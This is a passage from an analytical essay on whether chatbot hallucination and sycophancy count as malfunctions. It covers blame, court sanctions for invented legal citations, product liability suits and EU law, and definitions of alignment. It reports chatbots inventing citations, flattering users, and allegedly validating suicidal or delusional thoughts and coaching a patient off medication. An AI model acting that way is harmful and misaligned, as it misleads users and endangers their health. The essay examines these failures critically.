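Undeserved praise should be judged differently. Suppose an assistant corrects every mistake in a mediocre short story and then calls the story brilliant. If the assistant's function is to help the writer improve the story, it has largely performed that function, with the side effect that the praise may mislead her about her chances of publication. A comparable assistant could give the same corrections without the compliment, so this is a misfunction rather than a failure to perform. If she asked only whether the story was good enough to submit, the assistant failed to perform its function, because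 the undeserved praise was its answer.

The hardest cases are quarrels like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. When a man asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother, there may be no fact for the assistant to get wrong, and he will probably rate it higher if it takes his side. It arguably still gives him bad advice if it ignores his brother's point of view, and the sycophantic AI in the experiments was less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Whether such bad advice is a malfunction depends on whether the product offers advice or only company, and many people use the same chatbot for both.

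## Who is to blame under each answer?

When a car's brakes fail without warning and the driver hits a wall, we don't usually blame the driver. People often reason about chatbots in a similar way. If an invented citation is a malfunction, they see the company that made the chatbot as unlucky, like the driver. If the chatbot was working as trained, they hold the company responsible, because it got what it trained for.

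Neither half of the inference is reliable. Brake failure doesn't excuse a mechanic who saw the brake line leaking and returned the car anyway. It wouldn't excuse the driver either if the brakes had failed the week before and he had ignored it. His excuse was that he could neither expect nor prevent the failure, and that may not be true of anyone else. A company that knows from its own tests that its assistant invents one reference in five, and still sells it as a research tool, is in the mechanic's position.

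The other half fails because training can have effects that its designers could not have foreseen. Suppose a company trained an assistant on human ratings before anyone had reported that this can produce sycophancy. It told its raters to reward the truth and ran every test it could think of, but the raters slightly preferred agreement and training amplified the preference. The assistant is doing what training selected for, yet it is hard to say what the company did wrong. OpenAI did not have this excuse when it released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, because researchers had by then been publishing on sycophancy for more than two years.

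Blame depends on control and foresight, and deciding whether hallucination and sycophancy count as malfunctions doesn't settle either. Aristotle excused people for what they did under compulsion or through ignorance, but not if the ignorance was their own fault. So we should judge foresight by what a person could have found out with reasonable effort.

### "Hallucination" or "bullshit"?

In their Scientific American article *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that the word "hallucination" hides who is at fault.

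Hicks and his colleagues give the dagger Macbeth sees as an example of a real hallucination. Macbeth's eyesight normally shows him the world, but here it goes wrong. They argue that ChatGPT has no comparable ability that could go wrong, because it is designed only to produce text that sounds human, and nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. They prefer the word "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants to hide the truth, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. By this definition, ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its answer is right. They add that if we talk as though the program were an agent, we may shift the blame away from the people who programmed it or used it.

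The argument assumes that truth is not part of a language model's purpose. That assumption fits a base model better than an assistant whose developers rewarded accurate answers, because those developers checked answers for truth, though imperfectly.

Calling a model's output "bullshit" may also misdirect blame. We object to a bullshitter because he ought to care about the truth, but a program can't care about it any more than a stone can. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, in Times Higher Education, points out that Frankfurt's project was a moral one, and a moral charge needs someone who can be guilty of it. Treating ChatGPT as the bullshitter again draws attention away from its makers.

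Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both words, along with "confabulation", which psychologists use for filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive. A metaphor should explain an unfamiliar thing by comparing it with a familiar one. It can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say which parts correspond, or because the familiar thing is itself poorly understood. Pantsar and Fabry argue that "hallucination" fails in all these ways, since researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are, a chatbot has no conscious perceptions, and producing language is a kind of action, whereas hallucinating is a kind of perceiving.

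Hicks and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Hard bullshit comes from a speaker who intends to mislead people about what he is up to, and soft bullshit from a speaker without that intention. They say that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda, and that ChatGPT has none. The case for calling its output hard bullshit is that ChatGPT's task is to make readers think they are reading the words of a being with beliefs. Pantsar and Fabry reply that this changes the subject from the program's mistakes to its developers' intentions, and they see no evidence that the developers intended to deceive anyone.

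Pantsar and Fabry would rather call an answer "wrong" or "factually incorrect" than a "hallucination". They classify such mistakes as "issues", a broad term for problems in developing and using software, rather than "bugs", because a bug would mean that the program wasn't running as its programmers intended. They also suspect that companies like the word "hallucination" because it disguises a weakness in the product.

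The best defence of Hicks and his colleagues is to apply their term, "bullshit", to people. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases it cites doesn't care whether they exist. A company that advertises reliable answers without measuring how reliable they are doesn't care whether its claim is true. Both fit Frankfurt's description of a bullshitter, and both can be blamed for it.

The best reply to Pantsar and Fabry is that "hallucination" has become an ordinary technical term, like "mouse" for the computer device. A researcher who defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood isn't relying on any theory of perception. This reply works better for specialists than for the public because, as Pantsar and Fabry warn, some people may take the word literally when the program talks like a person.

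Plain words can also be too broad. "Wrong" covers both a misdescribed court case and an invented one. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis of 3,609 errors in American cases, of which 53% were made-up citations, 26% misdescriptions of real cases and 20% false quotations. These errors often need different remedies. But "made-up citation" is also plain, so a writer can follow Pantsar and Fabry's advice and still be precise. Their word "issue" is less helpful because it doesn't suggest that anyone could be at fault.

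Neither side tests whether the choice of word changes whom people blame. An experimenter could give two groups the same story about a lawyer and a chatbot, with "hallucinated" in one version and "made up" in the other, and ask how much of the blame the company deserves.

### Who could have prevented it?

Developers have the most control, since they choose the training data and rewards and decide when to release the model. They can also measure how often a model invents facts or gives in to baseless objections. Engineers never control everything their software does, as de Haas and Houkes point out, but someone with partial control can still be partly to blame. If no training method removes every error, developers can be excused for the errors that remain after reasonable efforts, but not for those that a comparable model avoids.

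Preference raters have very little control because each makes a tiny contribution to a reward model that depends on thousands of other choices. A rater who slightly prefers an apologetic answer can't know how far training will magnify her preference, and she may have no way to look up the facts. A rater who ignores her instructions and clicks at random does something wrong, but the people who write the instructions and decide how to use the ratings have far more influence.

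Benchmark designers decide how their tests award points. Those who gave no credit for "I don't know" probably thought they were measuring knowledge, not training models. Since Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of scoring encourages models to guess, it has been harder for designers to say they couldn't foresee the effect. Still, a developer who wants to discourage guessing can run the same test and subtract points for wrong answers, so a benchmark's scoring rule is a poor excuse for a company that trains its model to guess.

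Deployers, the companies that build products on a model, know more than the developer does about what their customers need. A company that sells a legal research tool knows that its customers need real cases. Connecting the model to a database of cases helps, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A deployer that has seen figures like these can foresee that its tool will hallucinate too if it does nothing more. It can also check each citation before showing it to the customer. Damien Charlotin advertises an automated checker he developed for this purpose in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his online database of court decisions.

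Users decide whether to rely on an answer. Pantsar and Fabry give them some of the responsibility for dealing with chatbots' mistakes, but add that users first need some idea of how the software works. A lawyer can take a few minutes to look up a case that a chatbot cites, but it is harder for users to protect themselves against sycophancy. A man who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his brother can't look up the answer, and flattery makes him less inclined to doubt what the chatbot tells him. He may then give the response a thumbs-up, which could make the next version of the model more flattering, but he can hardly be expected to know that.

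A developer's fault doesn't automatically reduce the user's, because shares of blame need not add up to a fixed total. If a chemist sells an unlabelled bottle and a nurse gives its contents to a patient without finding out what they are, the chemist's carelessness doesn't make the nurse any less careless.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible, which he called a *responsibility gap*. According to the summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026), he reasoned that learning systems are so unpredictable and opaque that it becomes increasingly difficult to hold their designers or operators fully responsible for particular outcomes.

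The chatbot itself probably can't take the blame. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots apologise only because they echo the kinds of things people say, and that there are reasons to doubt they are moral agents capable of a real apology.

However, someone can be responsible for a tendency without being able to predict each of its effects. Suppose an assistant makes up one citation in a thousand, and lawyers ask it for a million citations a month. Its developer can't predict which citations will be false, but can expect about a thousand false ones a month. Similarly, a brewery that uses weak bottles can't excuse itself by saying that nobody could have known which ones would burst, because it knows that some will.

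This reply is strongest when the developer chose a reward that obviously favours the behaviour, such as one that never penalises wrong guesses. The developer then has both control and foresight, so there is no gap in responsibility.

Developers don't always foresee the effects of the reward they choose, though. One that rewards thumbs-up ratings to satisfy users may get a model that flatters them. The developer is to blame if published research or reasonable testing would have revealed this effect before release. A responsibility gap remains only if neither would have, and it starts to close once the effect is discovered, because the developer can then warn users, retrain the model or withdraw it, and is responsible for what it decides.

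*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes a different gap, which concerns the commitment people make when they state something. A colleague who says that a court decided a case in 1998 commits herself to the truth of that claim, and her listener is entitled to hold her to it. When a chatbot produces the same sentence, it isn't clear that anyone has made that commitment. The paper argues that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy doesn't solve the problem. A developer could therefore be to blame for a high rate of false citations without having vouched for any of them.

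A lawyer who signs a court brief takes responsibility for the authorities it cites, whoever or whatever found them.

### Invented citations in court

Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that Charlotin's database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The database includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material or, in a few instances, discussed an allegation of this. Many false citations must have escaped notice, and not every entry led to a punishment.

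The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and says hallucination is largely a technical problem that can be partly fixed. If he is right, developers had some control over it all along. But the recent figures may still rise as earlier cases are added. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, and at least 33 of them must date from before the last quarter.

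Most of these filings in the United States come from people who are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 1,492 American cases, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may not know that a chatbot can invent a convincing case, or where to check whether a case is real. They are still responsible for what they file, but they have a better excuse than a lawyer does.

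A professional's share of the blame may depend little on whether hallucination counts as a malfunction. In a New York trademark case, for example, a lawyer cited 14 nonexistent decisions. After the court ordered him to explain the citations, his response contained another false one. He then proposed a further brief that cited another nonexistent case.

Suppose first that the lawyer's AI system malfunctioned. It had learned to decline when it couldn't identify a real case, but it failed to do so. The lawyer could then compare himself to the driver whose brakes failed. That excuse would be reasonable if a research tool with a long record of accuracy had failed for the first time. But according to National Law Review, the judge found that he knew his way of using AI was highly likely to produce faulty citations. He could also have looked the cases up through a bar library. The malfunction doesn't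 excuse the developer either, if it knew about the fault and could have repaired it or warned customers.

The system may instead have been working as trained, because its developer had rewarded correct guesses and hadn't penalised wrong ones. In that case, the developer is responsible for choosing that reward, provided it could foresee the result. The lawyer's position is almost unchanged, because he had the same warnings and access to the library. The judge held that filing cases without reading them would have broken the rules even if she accepted his whole explanation. The main difference between the two answers is whether they imply that the developer should have repaired a fault or chosen a better reward.

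The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the false citations. She also entered a default judgment against his client. A person can therefore suffer much of the harm from a mistake without being to blame for it. Courts sometimes penalise lawyer and client together. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes another New York case, in which a judge imposed a joint financial penalty on the plaintiff and its lawyer. The judge based the penalty on other misconduct, including an improper purpose behind the lawsuit, and treated signs of AI drafting as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned his duties.

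A New Mexico lawyer tried to blame the technology. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that Stephen Aarons asked ChatGPT to summarise a murder trial and filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. He called this an honest mistake with a "sometimes unstable technology" and said he hadn't understood how far AI could hallucinate. Justice C. Shannon Bacon asked whether he watched the news, since lawyers' reliance on hallucinations was "an above-the-fold story every single day". The court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt. Even if "hallucination" is a flawed metaphor, news stories that used the word had made the risk easy to foresee.

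Lawyers who buy a specialist product still have a duty to check its output. In a federal appeal where the lawyer had used a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, the court said that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted company provides the software. Courts also look at what lawyers do after someone finds the mistake. Vaquill AI cites a case in which an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Part of the penalty was therefore for her conduct afterwards, for which she was responsible whether or not the chatbot had malfunctioned.

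These decisions divide the fault among the people before the court, and the companies that make and sell the software usually aren't among them. The court often doesn't know which company's product was involved. In 466 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers, the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

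## Does the law treat these outputs as product defects?

A court has reason to examine a chatbot when someone sues its maker for selling a defective product, but usually not when fining a lawyer for citing a case the chatbot invented. Under *strict liability*, the claimant must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that the company was careless. A product can have a legal defect or a malfunction without having the other.

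### Three kinds of defect

American product liability is mostly state law, but many courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a textbook chapter, reprints its section 2, which recognises three kinds of defect:

1. A product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, however careful its maker was.
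2. It has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced its foreseeable risks, and the lack of that alternative makes it not reasonably safe.
3. It has a *warning defect* if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced those risks, and the lack of them makes it not reasonably safe.

A thermostat has a manufacturing defect if its metal strip is fitted backwards, because it doesn't match the drawings. It has a design defect if it matches the drawings but its contacts are so close together that they melt and start a fire, when a wider gap would have cost only a few pence. It may have a warning defect if the contacts melt only in damp rooms and the instructions don't mention damp.

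A court tests for a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with its own design, and for a design defect by comparing that design with a reasonable alternative. The maker therefore can't escape liability for a design defect by showing that the product worked as designed. The same applies to a chatbot that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery, since the reward is part of the design and a reasonable alternative might have been safer.

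The difference between a manufacturing defect and a design defect can decide a case. Tiburicio Ledesma's new Ford pickup had done about 4,100 miles when it lurched and hit two parked cars, and its rear axle came apart. He blamed a manufacturing defect, while Ford said the crash had broken the axle. A jury awarded him $215,380, but in 2007 the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told jurors that a manufacturing defect requires a departure from Ford's "specifications or planned output". Without that instruction, they could have held Ford liable for the truck's design without proof that a safer one existed.

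Someone suing over a flattering chatbot might try to use the Texas wording. She could argue that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a manufacturing defect because OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the update departed from OpenAI's planned output. OpenAI could not rebut this just by showing that every copy behaved the same way, since a bad batch of steel can weaken every truck in a production run. The better reply is that the Model Spec states how the finished model should behave, not how to build it. If a bridge falls down although its builders followed the drawings, the design was bad, even though the engineers intended the bridge to stand. On Baker's account, the bridge malfunctions because it fails at its intended function. But it has no manufacturing defect, because it follows its intended design.

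Most complaints about chatbots therefore fit the second kind of defect best. Asking whether there was a reasonable alternative is similar to asking whether a misfunction was avoidable, and an alternative that is possible only in principle is not enough. For the flattering update to GPT-4o, the obvious alternative is the earlier version, which OpenAI restored. For hallucination, it is a model that answers "I don't know" more often. A company could object that such a model would give fewer useful answers, but this would be a weak defence of o4-mini, because gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA and gave almost as many correct answers.

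Not every state requires proof of an alternative design. Connecticut's highest court has rejected the requirement, and California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, also lets some claimants argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that standard, an invented answer could become harder to call a defect as more people learn that chatbots make things up, because they may expect less of them.

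### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

Under what lawyers call the *malfunction doctrine*, a court can infer that a product was defective even if nobody can identify the faulty part. Section 3 of the Restatement allows this when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. Courts have let juries decide such claims about the steering of a month-old car and the power cord of a coffee maker that its owner had used once.

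The doctrine helps a claimant prove a defect but doesn't make malfunction a fourth kind of defect. Its scope is also narrow. In *Ledesma*, the Texas court said that a malfunction alone generally isn't enough to prove a defect in Texas. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, Porter (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, refused to apply the doctrine to a 2002 Ford Explorer. Millentine Coates said that its airbags opened for no reason while she was driving and that she then crashed into a hillside. Her expert recommended taking apart the module that controls the airbags, but nobody did. Porter held that the doctrine didn't apply because the car still existed and Coates could have had it inspected further. Courts elsewhere disagree about this. Porter added that after 14 years, three owners and several repairs, Coates couldn't show that any defect dated from the original sale.

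Age would be less of a problem for someone suing over a language model, because its weights don't wear out. The rule about inspection might be a bigger problem. The company normally still has the weights, so the product is available, but examining them won't reveal anything like a cracked bolt, and a claimant might have all the evidence and still be unable to identify a defect. The doctrine's stated purpose is to help people who lack direct evidence through no fault of their own, and courts would have to decide whether evidence counts as missing when nobody can interpret it.

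The doctrine is also difficult to apply to hallucination. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a law firm's article, reports that a court rejected the doctrine where the alleged failure was a known risk of the product. If good chatbots also invent facts occasionally, one invented fact doesn't show that a chatbot is defective, just as one miss doesn't show that a missile is faulty. The doctrine would fit better if a chatbot failed in a way that good chatbots don't, such as telling a user who asked about train times to swallow bleach.

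### Two cases about false statements

The two best-known rulings on false statements by chatbots did not depend on product liability. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after booking. The airline's policy did not allow this. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on) and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

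Neither side explained to the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and it might not have been a language model. The tribunal did not need to decide whether the chatbot had malfunctioned, because Air Canada was responsible for the information on its website, whether a person had written it or a program had generated it. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

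In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation over a clear hallucination. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement, although the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, that Walters had not shown the necessary fault by OpenAI, and that he could not recover damages. The journalist had seen warnings about errors, did not believe the accusation and never published it. The ruling doesn't imply that ChatGPT was working properly, because an answer can be wrong without being defamatory.

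Product liability mainly concerns injury to people and damage to property, so it was a poor fit for both Moffatt, who had lost money, and Walters, who complained about his reputation. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a case that fits better because the alleged harm is physical. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he therefore delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the blood supply to the lungs.

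### Suits that treat agreement as a defect

Several families have filed lawsuits alleging that a chatbot encouraged or validated a relative's dangerous thoughts. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death by suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the app Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed.

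At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the question. The judge's distinction is also hard to apply to sycophancy. A reward for thumbs-up ratings is clearly part of a chatbot's design, but a reply such as "You're right to be angry" looks like an expressed idea, and the chatbot may have produced it because of that reward.

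In 2025 Matt and Maria Raine brought a case against OpenAI over the suicide of their son Adam, who was 16. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts". OpenAI denies responsibility and says that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse or unintended use of ChatGPT. In late 2026, the newspaper still listed the case among suits against OpenAI, along with a claim that ChatGPT's design and patterns of response worsened the mental illness of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. One of four wrongful death suits from November 2025 calls ChatGPT "defective and inherently dangerous". None of these claims or denials is a court finding.

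In December 2025, dozens of American state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that such outputs might break state law, and asked for safety tests and independent audits. The letter was not a ruling that any particular model was defective, but it may matter in later cases, because the companies that received it will find it hard to claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

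Users and families continued to file suits in 2026. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a claim that ChatGPT worsened the delusions of a man with bipolar disorder because it lacked safeguards. In October the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) lists product liability and negligence among the claims, and reports that one complaint, over the death of a 15-year-old, describes ChatGPT as designed to maximise engagement.

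The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, argue that OpenAI could have used a safer alternative design. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her medicine over about 25 days and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed that she was stopping, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. She died in February 2026. "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed," her parents say in their complaint. They point out that OpenAI's Model Spec makes the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice.

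The argument would show that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule, but not that the rule would have worked. Training can make a model follow a rule more often, but may not make it do so every time. A firm ban on advice about prescriptions might also stop the model from giving useful advice, such as telling a patient not to stop taking a drug suddenly. A court would have to weigh that loss against the deaths and injuries the ban might prevent. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. It had not yet answered the complaint in court when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

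### The new European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules. It counts software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (9 December in the original text, before a correction in May 2026). An older chatbot can also come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially, because it then counts as a new product.

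Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public may reasonably expect. Courts have to consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what any particular group of users needs. Because the test is safety rather than fitness for use, a chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would probably not be defective, even though it would be useless.

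Courts must also take account of a product's ability to learn after release. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a manufacturer remains liable for harm from a product that it designed with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour. The responsibility gap therefore matters less in practice, because a victim may receive compensation even if nobody could have predicted the particular answer that harmed her and nobody deserves moral blame for it.

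A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared only after release, if a software update under its control caused the defect. OpenAI therefore couldn't use this defence for an update like the one that made GPT-4o more flattering. A chatbot doesn't become defective in European law just because a rival releases one that hallucinates less, although the rival's success may gradually change what the public expects.

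The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used professionally. Psychological harm is especially relevant to sycophancy. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it wouldn't help a lawyer fined for citing invented cases or a passenger who overpays for a ticket.

The directive may also not cover harm from hallucination, because it applies to AI systems but not to information, such as the contents of an e-book. If an e-book wrongly describes a poisonous mushroom as safe, a reader who eats one has no claim under the directive. If a chatbot makes the same mistake, its maker could argue that the harm came from information. A user who ate the mushroom could reply that the harm came from the behaviour of an AI system, which is a product. The user's argument seems stronger, because the chatbot generated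 the answer for her and its training affected how likely the mistake was. Courts will have to decide whether to accept it.

### Proving a defect in Europe

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But a court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes, which anyone would notice without an expert. Few hallucinations are likely to qualify. A made-up drug dosage may look like a correct one, and the user may discover the error only by consulting a doctor. A sycophantic answer can look like kindness.

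Another presumption, which may be more useful, applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the difficulty of explaining an AI system's inner workings as an example. Once the claimant presents a plausible case, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include test results or records of what training rewarded. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

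It can also defend itself by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defence would be weak against claims about hallucination or sycophancy in general, since researchers have published on both for years. It might succeed for a newly discovered behaviour that no existing test could have found.

These rules take full effect only when member states put them into national law, because a person generally can't sue a private company under an EU directive alone. The deadline is 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had prepared drafts. Germany has since finished too, publishing its new act in the official gazette on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).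 Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia in early November, omitting Lithuania and Germany.

At least four states had passed their laws by early December, while others were clearly going to finish late or just before the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported the same day that Ireland had not published a draft, although the Irish government said it would meet the deadline.

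National laws will also differ. Finland does not let manufacturers argue in their defence that science could not have revealed the defect, and Finland and Sweden propose to make the presumption for complex cases easier to use. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI systems should also count as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that this is only a consultation and that the final report is due in late 2027.

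### What warnings can do

Most chatbots come with a warning that they can make mistakes. Its legal effect depends on the claim, as the table shows.

| Claim | Example | Result so far | Effect of a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | *Moffatt* | Air Canada liable | Can make it unreasonable to rely on the statement, but the correct policy on another page did not save Air Canada |
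| Defamation | *Walters* | Judgment for OpenAI | Helped to show that a reasonable reader would not take the output as fact |
| Design defect in the United States | *Garcia*, *Raine*, the Wan family's suit | *Garcia* settled; allegations unproven in the others | Does not by itself excuse a design if a reasonable alternative would have been safer |
| Warning defect in the United States | *Garcia* | Settled | Defeats the claim if it was adequate |
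| Defective product under the EU directive | Future cases | None yet under the new rules | Affects what people may expect, but cannot make an otherwise defective product safe |

A warning is more useful against hallucination, which users can often check for, than against sycophancy. A warning that a chatbot may agree too readily doesn't help users identify which compliments to ignore, and the compliments may persuade them that the warning applies to other people. A better design may therefore be the only effective protection against sycophancy.

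A company's conditions of use can forbid users to seek medical advice, but that use is still foreseeable if the company knows that millions do so anyway. Under the EU directive, foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. A company also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. A court may still reduce the person's compensation if their carelessness contributed to the harm, for example if they ignored a clear warning about a particular drug.

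### Defects without malfunctions

A product can be legally defective even if, under some theories of function, it has not malfunctioned. Suppose a company trained a chatbot to hold people's attention, and it held one user's attention by agreeing with his delusions until he became ill. If its function was to hold attention, it performed that function well. That would be no defence to a design defect claim, and evidence that the company wanted the behaviour would probably make its position worse.

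A chatbot's malfunction can also fall largely outside product liability law, which exists mainly to decide who pays for injuries. A chatbot that invents a dissertation title may fail at the function of answering factual questions, but a false title rarely injures anyone, even if it wastes a reader's time. A customer who paid for reliable answers may have a claim under her contract, where fitness for use matters.

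A claimant also doesn't have to decide at the start whether a chatbot broke down or was badly designed. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges in her complaint that ChatGPT, in its conversations with the accused gunman, either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or "was never properly designed to recognize the threat". If the first is true, ChatGPT had a capacity to recognise threats that failed when it was needed, which is close to what philosophers mean by a malfunction. If the second is true, it never had that capacity, and whether it malfunctioned depends on whether recognising threats was one of its functions. Joshi can plead both, but whichever she proves, she must also show that the defect contributed to her husband's death.

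## Must an alignment failure be a malfunction?

AI researchers call a system *misaligned* when it doesn't behave as it should. A malfunctioning system doesn't behave as it should either, but whether misalignment is simply malfunction in an AI system depends on what the system is supposed to be aligned with, and researchers disagree about that. If misalignment is simply malfunction, then deciding whether hallucination and sycophancy are malfunctions would also settle whether they are alignment failures.

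### Aligned with what?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The intentions and values may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) starts with what a system's designers specify, then also considers the people who use the system or are affected by it. Because these groups want different things, the same model can be aligned by one standard and misaligned by another. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of the research, found that studies often don't make clear which values or norms they mean, or whose.

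If the standard is what the developer intends, both behaviours usually count as failures, because companies that sell assistants usually want accurate answers and sound advice. But *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that intention is ambiguous. With GPT-4o, OpenAI intended to reward thumbs-up ratings but did not intend to encourage flattery.

Alignment with the user resembles a problem that economists study, in which one person relies on another to act for her. *Positive AI* (2023) gives the example of a mechanic who suggests unnecessary repairs to increase the bill, although the car's owner wants good value. A chatbot that invents a dissertation title fails the user who asked for the real one. Sycophancy is harder to judge by this standard, because a man who shows a chatbot his business plan may want praise now but, on reflection, want to know whether the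 plan is good. Bengio and colleagues describe this conflict between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after more thought.

A published specification is easier to consult than anyone's wishes, and hallucination and sycophancy are both failures by the standards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications. However, if alignment meant following the specification, a company could turn a misaligned model into an aligned one by deleting a rule, without changing the model.

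Some researchers judge alignment by human welfare. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an AI is misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. A reward for lucky guesses or for pleasing the user clearly differs from their welfare. Individual answers are harder to classify. An invented dissertation title may waste ten minutes of a reader's time, while an invented drug dosage could kill her. Excessive praise for a dying man's poems might do him good. But an assistant that takes a user's side in a quarrel with his brother may harm the brother, who has never used it. *Aligned with Whom* (2022) therefore distinguishes *direct* alignment, with the goals of whoever operates the system, from *social* alignment, with the goals of society at large.

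Bad results can occur without misalignment, even if we judge alignment by welfare. If an assistant gives a woman a careful, honest assessment of her plan for a café, and the café fails because roadworks close the street, the assistant has done nothing wrong. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns that if harmful outcomes count as evidence of misalignment, the word becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. It compares this to reasoning from hindsight in law, and recommends setting the target in advance. It is also hard to choose when to judge the outcome, since a failed café might lead its owner to a better career.

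### Where the fault enters

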